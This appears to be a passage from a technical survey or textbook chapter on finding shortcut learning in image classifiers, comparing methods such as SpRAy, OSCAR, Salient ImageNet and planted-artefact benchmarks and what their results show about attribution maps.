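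An attribution map is therefore most useful when the candidate features lie in different parts of the image. In Waterbirds, the bird and the background are in different places, as are the lungs and the metal token in a chest X-ray, so a map with fine enough resolution can show which one a network uses. A map cannot separate the colour of a white swan or a polar bear from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. Annotations that mark the relevant pixels have the same limit, since a mask drawn around a coloured digit includes both its shape and its colour.

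## Finding spurious regions by comparing many maps

An attribution map explains one prediction, but a shortcut is a pattern across many predictions and may affect only part of a dataset. Suppose a mark in the corner decides the classification of a fifth of the images in a class. Someone who reads ten randomly chosen maps from that class has an 11% chance of missing every case. If the mark affects only 2% of the images, a reader needs about 150 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it once. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so checking all of them this way would take about 150,000 maps.

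Reading more maps helps only up to a point. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, note that maps are noisy, and that even when a model uses a shortcut consistently, the maps of some images may not show it. A reader with a single map also has nothing to compare it with. A bright patch in the background can look the same whether it comes from a shortcut, a suppressor variable or noise in the method.

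Several procedures therefore summarise or compare hundreds of maps. The maps alone do not determine which regions count as spurious, so each procedure needs another source of information to decide this.

### Clustering the maps: Spectral Relevance Analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images whose attribution maps look alike. Each group may correspond to a different way the network arrives at the same label.

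The procedure starts with a map for every image of a class, computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Lapuschkin and colleagues then shrink the maps by pooling the relevance of neighbouring pixels. Next they measure the similarity $w_{ij}$ between maps $i$ and $j$, collect these numbers in a matrix $W$, and compute

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}, \qquad L = D - W,$$

where $D$ has the sums $d_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for every group of maps that has no similarity to the rest. If the groups are nearly separate, the corresponding eigenvalues are small, and a jump called the eigengap follows them. Take four maps, two that highlight a corner and two that highlight an animal, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2, and the jump after the second suggests two groups. The eigenvectors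 supply coordinates for assigning each map to a group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design than deep networks that uses summary statistics of small image patches. It reached excellent test accuracy on horses, as did a deep network trained for comparison. SpRAy sorted the classifier's maps of horse images into four groups. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one group, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding in another, and on a copyright tag in the other two, one for portrait images and one for landscape. About a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test sets carried the tag, so using it improved the model's test score. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the problem.

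Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the tag mattered by editing the images. Cutting the tag out of horse images markedly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from car to horse. These edits are better evidence of reliance on the tag than the clusters are, because they measure it directly.

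The deep network had a different fault, in that it recognised some aeroplane images partly by their padding. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had padded the images at their borders, and in aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue. A large eigengap for the aeroplane class led them to the group of affected images, and changing the padding method had a strong effect on the network's output. They had missed this cue when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. One such case doesn't show how often comparing maps would reveal a cue that nobody had suspected.

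SpRAy needs an inspector to decide which groups reveal a fault. The hurdles are a hard case. A hurdle is no part of a horse, but it may go with horses in most collections of photographs, and the clusters contain no information about other collections. A class can also split for harmless reasons: Lapuschkin and colleagues mention a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) automates part of the inspection with a separability score, which compares the distance between a class's clusters with the spread inside them, and uses it to rate classes and clusters as suspect. But well-separated clusters of sails and wheelhouses would score high too, so someone still has to look at the images. (Clusters can also serve as group labels for retraining a model, a use for which Delzer and Bender found SpRAy unreliable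 when features are complex or groups very small.)

### Averaging over named parts of the image

SpRAy compares maps position by position. Hinns and Martens argue that a watermark that moves around the image would therefore produce a separate cluster for each position. SpRAy split the horse tag by image orientation, which seems to be a mild case of this.

Their alternative is the segment attribution table. A segmentation model, which outlines objects that a user names in words, produces a mask $M_k$ for each name $k$, with ones on the pixels of that part and zeros elsewhere. If $A$ is the attribution map, the table entry for that part is its mean attribution,

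$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{\sum_{x,y} (M_k)_{xy} \, A_{xy}}{\sum_{x,y} (M_k)_{xy}}.$$

Hinns and Martens take the absolute value after averaging, so positive and negative scores within a part can cancel. They then rank the parts within each image and average over images. The watermark now has a single row in the table, wherever it appears in an image.

To test this, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras after placing a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images. They varied the proportion of marked zebra images across networks and gave the segmentation model twelve names, including "watermark". The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra images had it. At about 25%, accuracy still differed by only 3.6 points between a fully marked test set and a clean one. At the highest proportion, the difference was 50 points, because the network called every unmarked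 image a horse.

The test was favourable because every image used to compute the tables contained the watermark, and the experimenters had included "watermark" in the list of segments. A cue that is not listed gets no row, and few people would have thought to list the padding around an aeroplane. The user of a segment attribution table therefore has to decide which segments to list and which rows should have low values.

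Mean attributions are also hard to interpret alone, because their scale depends on the method and the model. Hinns and Martens learned more by comparing two networks. One learned to recognise actions from photographs in which climbers were on rock walls and divers were under water. The other had the same design, but its training images included some of the same actions in other settings. Attribution to rock and water was generally lower in the less biased network, and attribution to the person was higher. This difference is better evidence of a shortcut than either network's mean attributions alone, because it reflects a change in how the scenery relates to the label.

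### Labelling a network's features by hand: Salient ImageNet

People can also inspect the features inside a network. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) worked with a ResNet-50 and called each of the 2,048 units in its last layer before the class scores a neural feature. Their network was robust, meaning that its training included images altered to mislead it. Earlier work had found that the features of such networks often respond to something a person can recognise, such as wires or open ground.

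For each class $i$, they ranked the features $j$ by

$$IV_{ij} = \bar{r}_j(i) \cdot w_{ij},$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the feature's mean activation over the images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects the feature to the class score. The product is the feature's average contribution to that score. Singla and Feizi kept the top five features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, 1,160 in all.

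For each feature, five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged whether it belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer counted. They saw the five images that activated the feature most, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. The altered copies help when a heatmap covers several things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the feature responded to the wires. The workers judged 160 features in 93 classes to be spurious, including all five features for each of the classes space bar, miniskirt and seat belt.

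Singla and Feizi extended these labels to many more images. For each feature, they took the 65 images in the class that activated it most, about 5% of the class's training images, and used their heatmaps as masks. A second group of workers compared the five images with the highest activation among the 65 with the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers thought the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both sets. Singla and Feizi did not run this check on the core features. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, contains 52,521 images with masks for core and spurious regions.

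These masks show where a feature is active, not how much a region contributes to the output. The heatmap does not use the weight $w_{ij}$, so it would be the same if the weight were zero or negative. The weight did influence which features people looked at, but it belongs to the robust network, not to the networks that Singla and Feizi later tested.

They measured the reliance of those other networks by adding noise in proportion to the mask,

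$$x + \sigma \, (z \odot m),$$

where $z$ is random noise, $m$ the mask and $\sigma$ the strength. They preferred noise to black patches because a network that has never seen a black patch may fail for that reason alone. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes, or male ducks, with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered that by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

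The outside information here comes from annotators, who judge what belongs to the object. Singla and Feizi call a feature spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. The water around a drake therefore counts as spurious even if, like the sea around a whale, it is invariant. The method can also find only patterns that the robust network has a feature for, and Singla and Feizi add that it may miss cues with no particular location, such as gender or race.

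### Comparing three models: OSCAR

An auditor who suspects a particular attribute, such as a patient's sex, can train other models to compare against. Achara and colleagues, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), do this in a procedure called OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), which uses these networks:

- The audited model predicts the label, and its training data may contain the spurious correlation.
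- The balanced model predicts the same label, but its training data contain the attribute in roughly equal proportions for every label.
- The attribute model learns from the balanced data to predict the attribute itself.

OSCAR computes an attribution map from each model for every test image. It divides the image into regions and ranks them by mean attribution, with 1 for the most important. For each model, it then takes the median rank of each region over all test images to form a profile. Using ranks removes differences in scale between the models' maps.

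If the audited model relies on the attribute, its profile should resemble that of the attribute model. Some resemblance is innocent, however, because both may concentrate on the centre of the image, as the balanced model does too. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which measures how closely two profiles agree once the part that a linear fit on the other profile can predict has been removed. With $A$ for the audited model, $B$ for the balanced model, $S$ for the attribute model and $r$ for ordinary correlations, shortcut alignment is

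$$\rho_{AS \cdot B} = \frac{r_{AS} - r_{AB}\, r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}.$$

Exchanging $B$ and $S$ gives task alignment, the agreement between the audited and balanced models beyond what the attribute model accounts for.

Here is an invented example with five regions of a face, where the label is hair colour and the attribute is sex.

| Region | Audited model | Balanced model | Attribute model |
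|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Mouth | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cheeks | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Forehead | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Hair | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The ordinary correlations are $r_{AS} = 0.6$, $r_{AB} = 0.2$ and $r_{SB} = -0.6$. Shortcut alignment is then $0.72 / 0.784 = 0.92$, and task alignment is $0.56 / 0.64 = 0.88$. Both are high because the audited model ranks the hair first, as the balanced model does, and then the mouth and jaw, which the attribute model ranks highest. A model can use both the right feature and the shortcut, so a high shortcut alignment does not mean that it does not use the hair. The two numbers are also not shares of the model's total reliance.

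OSCAR locates the shortcut by splitting the partial correlation into one term per region. Each term is the product of the audited model's and the attribute model's standardised residuals, which are the differences between a region's actual rank and the rank that the balanced model's profile predicts. In this example the cheeks account for 56% of the total, the hair for 27%, the mouth and forehead for 7% each and the jaw for 4%. The cheeks would be the brightest region on the contribution map, even though both models give them little attention. Both rank the cheeks last, at 5, where the balanced model's profile predicts 3, so both residuals are positive and so is their product. Using only five regions exaggerates this effect, but it can occur on any grid.

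Achara and colleagues made sex spuriously correlated with the label in three datasets: CelebA (face photographs, labelled for blond hair), CheXpert (chest X-rays, labelled for fluid around the lungs) and ADNI (brain MRI scans, labelled for Alzheimer's disease). The training sets for the audited CelebA and CheXpert models each had 10,000 images, with only 25 from each of the two rare combinations of sex and label, such as blond men.

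| Dataset | Shortcut alignment, ResNet-50 | Shortcut alignment, InceptionV3 | Accuracy of the ResNet-50 attribute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.86 | 98.0% |
| CheXpert | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.80 | 92.4% |
| ADNI | 0.89 | not tested | 79.3% |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the image into regions. For the brain scans, Achara and colleagues used an anatomical atlas of 95 regions. Because the attribute model for these scans misclassifies one patient in five, they treat its map as a rough guide to where the signal for sex lies.

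High shortcut alignment in models designed to have a shortcut proves little, since a faulty measure could be high everywhere. As a better test, the researchers weakened the shortcut by raising the rare combinations from 25 images each to 2,000 each. Worst-group accuracy rose and shortcut alignment fell, towards zero on CheXpert and below zero on CelebA. The ordinary correlation between the audited and attribute models changed much less on CheXpert, which supports removing the balanced model's influence first. The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could predict sex from the audited model's internal features. On CelebA, its AUC was 0.982 for the most skewed training set and 0.972 for the balanced one. Both networks contained information about sex, but the skewed one relied on it far more, which the AUC alone would not have shown.

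The contribution maps for the skewed CelebA models highlighted the lower part of the face. The CheXpert maps were spread out, which Achara and colleagues tentatively link to the shadow of breast tissue.

OSCAR also reports p-values, obtained by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, but these probably overstate how significant the correlations are. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar attributions, especially in the default Grad-CAM maps, which for a ResNet-50 start as a grid of only 7 × 7 numbers. Shuffling destroys that similarity. The trend across training sets does not depend on these p-values.

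Like a single map, OSCAR cannot separate a shortcut from an invariant feature in the same place. If a CelebA model used hair length to infer sex, and sex to infer hair colour, its attribution would fall on the hair, as it would for a model that used hair colour itself. The images must also be roughly aligned, or the same region will contain different things in different images.

The outside information is the attribute label, which someone must have recorded for every training image. The auditor uses these labels to assemble the balanced training set, which is in effect a second environment where the attribute no longer predicts the class label. Comparing the audited and balanced models does for networks roughly what refitting did for the two-feature linear model, but only for the attribute that the auditor chose to balance. If a hospital's markings predict the disease in both training sets,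 both models will use them, and the shared reliance will count as task alignment.

### From one map per dataset to shortcut groups

OSCAR produces one contribution map for a whole dataset. This works better for cropped faces than for birds, which can be anywhere in the picture. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, instead compute the two alignments separately for each image, which gives each image its own shortcut map and task map. They keep only the positive terms, join the two maps, and look for recurring patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each image's maps as a mixture of a few shared patterns. They call these patterns shortcut groups and used eight in most experiments. An image can belong to several groups to different degrees.

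The experiments used five datasets, each with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The datasets were CelebA, CheXpert, a new version of Waterbirds, Camelyon17 (tissue samples, with the medical centre as the attribute) and ISIC2019 (skin lesions, with the source collection as the attribute).

On Waterbirds, where the bird is known to be the relevant feature, the maps from a ViT highlighted sensible regions. The bird covers 13.4% of the average image. Of the regions with the highest task contribution over the whole dataset, 57.5% lay on the bird, compared with 7.9% of those with the highest shortcut contribution. Shortcut regions overlapped with birds even less when computed within each shortcut group, since a single map for the whole dataset had blurred the difference.

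The groups also helped to find errors. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network, compared with 20% for a random fifth. But ranking images by low task alignment alone found more errors in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network. Shortcut alignment alone did much worse and was no better than chance on Camelyon17. So errors occurred mainly where the audited model's map disagreed with the balanced model's, and resemblance to the attribute model added little. One likely reason is that each map explains the class its own model predicted, so when the audited model is wrong and the balanced model is right, the maps differ partly because they explain different classes. Comparing the two models' predictions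 directly might find many of the same errors without any maps.

The problem with the cheeks in the example above also applies to the new maps. To examine it, the researchers separated the regions that both models rank higher than expected from those that both rank lower. The first set contained most of the recognisable structure, such as faces, hair, lungs and birds, and the second was mostly diffuse or concentrated at the borders. They still used both sets in their main results, and warn that a positive contribution should not be taken as a measure of importance or as proof of a causal shortcut.

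### Hiding and suppressing the regions

If a contribution map locates a shortcut, hiding that region should change the model's behavior. Achara and colleagues first hid 12.5% of the regions in the input image, choosing those with the highest shortcut contribution, those with the highest task contribution, or a random set. They measured accuracy and the accuracy gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of label and attribute.

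Hiding the task regions, with masks taken from the shortcut groups, cut the ResNet's accuracy on Waterbirds by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Hiding the shortcut regions had little effect. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points, and the gap widened by 1.7 points when it should have narrowed. Occlusion may work poorly here because the cues are redundant. Most of a Waterbirds image is background, so the uncovered part still shows whether it is land or water. On CheXpert, hiding the shortcut regions narrowed the ResNet's gap by 5.9 points, but random masks narrowed it by 5.7. The occlusion results therefore support the task maps much better than the shortcut maps.

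Changing the network's internal features worked better. The 2025 version of this test multiplied the features at each location, just before the final classification step, by a weight that depended on the dataset's contribution maps. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffling the weights across locations left it at 21.1% on average. InceptionV3's rose from 17.2% to 38.0%. On CheXpert, the ResNet gained about four points and InceptionV3 lost one. Achara and colleagues chose the strength of the weights on three quarters of the balanced test images and measured the result on the remaining quarter, so some of the improvement depends on having images with known attributes from the test distribution.

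The 2026 version does without this tuning. It removes the overlap between an image's shortcut and task maps and rescales both to lie between 0 and 1, which gives $\Gamma^{\text{sc}}_i$ and $\Gamma^{\text{task}}_i$ for location $i$. It then multiplies the features there by

$$\gamma_i = (1 - \Gamma^{\text{sc}}_i)(1 + \Gamma^{\text{task}}_i).$$

The factor is 0 where the shortcut contribution is greatest, and at most 2 where only the task map is strong. The researchers can repeat the process with new maps from the altered network to suppress what remains of the shortcut. The table shows the accuracy gap, in points, for the ViT models, with maps from the shortcut groups.

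| Dataset | Audited model | After one round | After five rounds | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| CheXpert | 36.9 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | 41.6 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Camelyon17 | 31.6 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 11 |
| ISIC2019 | 38.2 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 14 |

One round of suppression narrowed the gap on every dataset without lowering overall accuracy. Suppression at shuffled locations was mostly neutral or harmful, so the locations matter. Maps from the shortcut groups usually worked better than one map for the whole dataset. ResNets benefited less reliably, and on CheXpert repeated suppression widened their gap by 6.2 points. Suppressing shortcut regions without strengthening task regions did not reliably help on Camelyon17 or ISIC2019, possibly because the attribute there shows in staining, colour or resolution, which affect the whole image and leave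 no region to suppress.

The last column of the table gives the harder comparison, with the balanced model that OSCAR and its extension need before they can produce any map. That model has a smaller gap than the suppressed one on all five datasets. Suppression could still be useful when the balanced model is less accurate overall, for instance because balancing discarded too much data. Otherwise, an auditor who wants a fairer classifier could use the balanced model.

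## Tests on models trained to use a known spurious feature

Researchers noticed the copyright tag on the horse photographs and the padding around the aeroplanes because these showed up in heatmaps. They cannot count the shortcuts that heatmaps miss in ordinary data, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts a network uses. To measure how well attribution maps work, researchers therefore add an artefact to the training images of one class, train a network, confirm that it depends on the artefact, and check whether its maps show the artefact.

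### Making sure that the network uses the planted feature

A network may not use a cue that predicts the label. A 2020 test placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched their class perfectly, and counted attribution on the animal as an error. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it could classify by the animal alone, the background alone or both, so a map that highlighted the animal may have been right.

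They raise a similar objection to the benchmark in Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. It compares maps between pairs of models and pairs of images where the relative importance of a feature is supposed to be known. Yang found that some methods are more likely than others to give high scores to unimportant features. But a network that classifies scenes can ignore an object that goes with the scene if the background is enough to classify every image correctly.

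Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by making the planted cue necessary. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content of the images can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r, 1 - r).$$

Next they add a cue, such as a watermark, to the images whose new label is positive. Any network whose expected accuracy exceeds $p^*$ must be using the cue. They set $r = 0.5$, which makes the original content useless for predicting the new label. On 200 test images, a network that ignored the cue would have about a $10^{-44}$ chance of reaching 95% accuracy.

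They trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurring, a change of brightness, a shift in hue or pixel noise. For the 70 or so networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of the total absolute attribution that fell on the altered region $F$,

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

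The share of a map's scores that falls inside the region should be close to 100%, because nothing outside the region helps. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image) consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. Randomly scattered scores would have averaged 40%.

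The region $F$ has to include every place where a cue could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the missing mark at the top, so attribution on the empty top edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier tests often counted such attribution as a mistake.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

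Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, keep the true labels and edit images to confirm that the network relies on the spurious feature. They ask whether an engineer who receives a trained network without knowing about its shortcut could find it with the available explanation methods.

Their first dataset consists of X-rays of children's hands, which a network sorts into five groups by bone age. The second contains knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and the third contains photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they planted one of three artefacts in a single class: a small text tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur applied to the background. People can easily see the tag and the stripes but are likely to overlook the blur. In the bone-age data, the artefact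 marked the pre-puberty group.

They measure reliance with a spurious score. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the class the network predicts for image $x$, let $j$ be the class that the artefact marks, and let $x^{+}$ be the image with the artefact added. The score is

$$P\big(\hat{y}(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big).$$

To compute the score for the tag, Adebayo and colleagues take untagged X-rays that the network assigns to other age groups, paste the tag in, and count how many the network then classifies as pre-puberty. They call a network spurious if its score is above 0.85 for any artefact, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. For each condition, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

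They computed maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. To compare two maps they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two pictures look. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. There are four comparisons:

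- Known signal: the maps of spurious networks on images with the artefact, compared with a correct map that highlights only the artefact.
- Unknown signal: the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the artefact. If these look alike, an engineer who sees only such images has no reason for suspicion.
- False alarm: the maps of spurious and normal networks on images with the artefact.
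- False alarm against the correct map: the maps of normal networks on images with the artefact, compared with the map that would be correct for a spurious network.

When the spurious signal was known, the maps seemed to detect the tag well. On the bone-age images, their similarity to the correct map was 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps of networks that did not rely on the tag also resembled the correct map.

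| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, spurious networks | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, normal networks | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee, spurious networks | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee, normal networks | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, spurious networks | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
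| Dogs, normal networks | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The normal networks scored between 0.41 and 0.81 across the three tasks. On the dog photographs, gradient maps resembled the tag more closely for networks that ignored it than for networks that used it. Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores for spurious networks and also for normal ones in every task, so it tended to highlight the tag whether or not the network relied on it.

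Some of this attribution may be accurate. A spurious score below 0.1 means that the tag rarely switches the prediction to the marked class, but the tag could still change the output slightly, and a normal network was not trained on inputs that contain it.

When the signal was unknown, the results are harder to interpret. On images without the tag, the similarity between the maps of spurious and normal networks was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the shortcut. By their own scale, though, 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity, so those maps did differ. This difference is a weak warning, because two harmless networks with different starting weights can also produce different maps, and an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

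The maps missed the blur even when the signal was known, with a similarity to the correct region of only 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods. Another table in the appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for bone-age networks trained on the blur. It seems to use the same measure under a different name, and the paper does not reconcile the two ranges. Zhou and colleagues, whose tests included blurring, also found that maps detect some artefacts much less well than others.

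The two cut-offs leave out networks that rely on an artefact only in part. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which introduces a method that explains predictions by hiding concepts in an image, varies the degree of reliance by adding a cue to the training images at four different rates. As the rate rises, accuracy on clean images falls, and a good method should then give less attribution to the real concepts in them. For the new method, the correlation between clean accuracy and attribution to the real concepts was 0.85 on CelebA's faces and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. This shows that the scores track reliance across networks that differ only in how often the cue appeared in training, but an auditor usually has only one network.

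### The study with 200 people

Image similarity is only a rough proxy for what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study. The 200 participants ranged from machine-learning researchers to people with no experience in the field, and about half had trained a model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of the two groups that the classifier might use spurious signals.

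Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influence-function results, or only the classifier's predictions. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as floppy ears or a tag. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
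|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led participants who knew nothing of the signal to clearly reject the spurious model. The explanations lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Telling participants about possible signals did not help those who saw SmoothGrad maps. Only the informed participants with TCAV rejected the model, and TCAV can reveal a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

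Other user studies are more favourable. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with attribution maps, concludes that maps are valuable for detecting bias, despite some risks. In two of the studies it covers, participants learned from maps to predict which of two very similar kinds of leaf a classifier would choose. In another, participants could not tell from the maps whether a classifier was using the image or its caption. The review found no convincing evidence that maps help people with simple image classification. Learning to predict a classifier's choices between two given classes is a narrower task than deciding whether it has some unnamed fault, which may partly explain the difference.

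### A trained classifier in place of the viewer

Attribution maps may contain differences that people fail to see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the human viewer with a second network. They trained 100 networks on images with a planted artefact and 100 on clean images. Using maps from 70 networks of each kind, they trained a classifier to tell from a single map whether the network that produced it had been trained with the artefact. They tested the classifier on maps of new images from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

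The score has a basis in information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible and the two kinds of map are equally common, its average loss in bits is

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\text{spurious maps}, \text{clean maps}),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions of maps are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because the classifiers they could train were seldom good enough for the equation to hold.

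The tests used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and three artefacts: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients.

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without artefact | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
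| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The most surprising results are in the columns for other classes, where the classifier identified the spurious networks almost perfectly even though the images have no artefact and do not belong to the class the artefact marks. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing unusual in the 3dshapes maps.

They also criticise the similarity measures. In a trial with artificial explanations, a heatmap of pure noise had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.965 to the correct region, against 1.000 for a perfect heatmap. The Explainer Divergence Score separated the two more clearly, with 0.51 for the noise and 0.82 for the perfect heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had found an SSIM close to zero between random images. The discrepancy could arise because SSIM depends on the range of pixel values the user assumes.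 Either way, an SSIM score means little without a baseline for the same kind of map.

The reply does not overturn the user study, because the two tests differ in what the judge knows beforehand. Cardozo and colleagues describe the artefact as unknown, but their classifier learned from 70 networks with that same artefact, and an engineer who could assemble such a collection would already know the artefact. A fairer test of discovery would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on one that relies on noise. The experiment does show that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's maps, including maps in which people see nothing wrong. But the shapes are much simpler than X-rays, and the scores for the two collections differ widely.

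### Cues that are missing from the image

A network that relies on a shortcut can make errors when the shortcut is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the corner of the sheep images in a training set of sheep and cows. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. Their Grad-CAM map for one of these errors mainly highlighted the sheep. The missing square caused the mistake, but the map could not highlight it because it was not in the image.

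Their solution is to compute the map on a training image. Let $L$ be the loss and $\theta$ the network's weights. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ for an image describes how the weights would have to change to fit that image better. The similarity of these gradients for a training image and a test image,

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(\text{train}), \nabla_\theta L(\text{test})\big),$$

is high if a training step on the first would also reduce the loss on the second, and negative if it would increase it. Bacha and George look for the training images with the most extreme values of $S$ and then take the gradient of $S$ with respect to their pixels. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the map highlighted the square.

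They tested whether such maps locate the right pixels by keeping only the top 10% of a training image's pixels, filling in the rest with an average value, and training for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.156, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. In another experiment, they added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a small dataset. As the proportion rose, more of the strongest attribution on the training images fell inside the patch. But the test images were ships with the patch pasted in, so the experiment measures how well the method finds a cue that is present in the test image. For an absent cue, the evidence is the sheep example. The method also needs the training data, which an outside auditor often lacks.

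Grad-CAM sometimes highlights a cue that is absent. An exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, trains a small network to separate cats from cars. Every training image of a car has a white 5 × 5 pixel marker in the top-left corner. A second network learns from the same images without markers. The table shows how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the marker's area.

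| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient peak in corner | Grad-CAM peak in corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with markers | marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with markers | clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

In the last row the corner is empty, yet the Grad-CAM map still peaks there in 92% of the images. This is not necessarily an error, because for this network a missing marker is evidence that the image shows a cat, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of the two watermarks. Birchfield suggests that Grad-CAM did better than the raw gradient because it averages over a whole feature map, smoothing out noise in single pixels.

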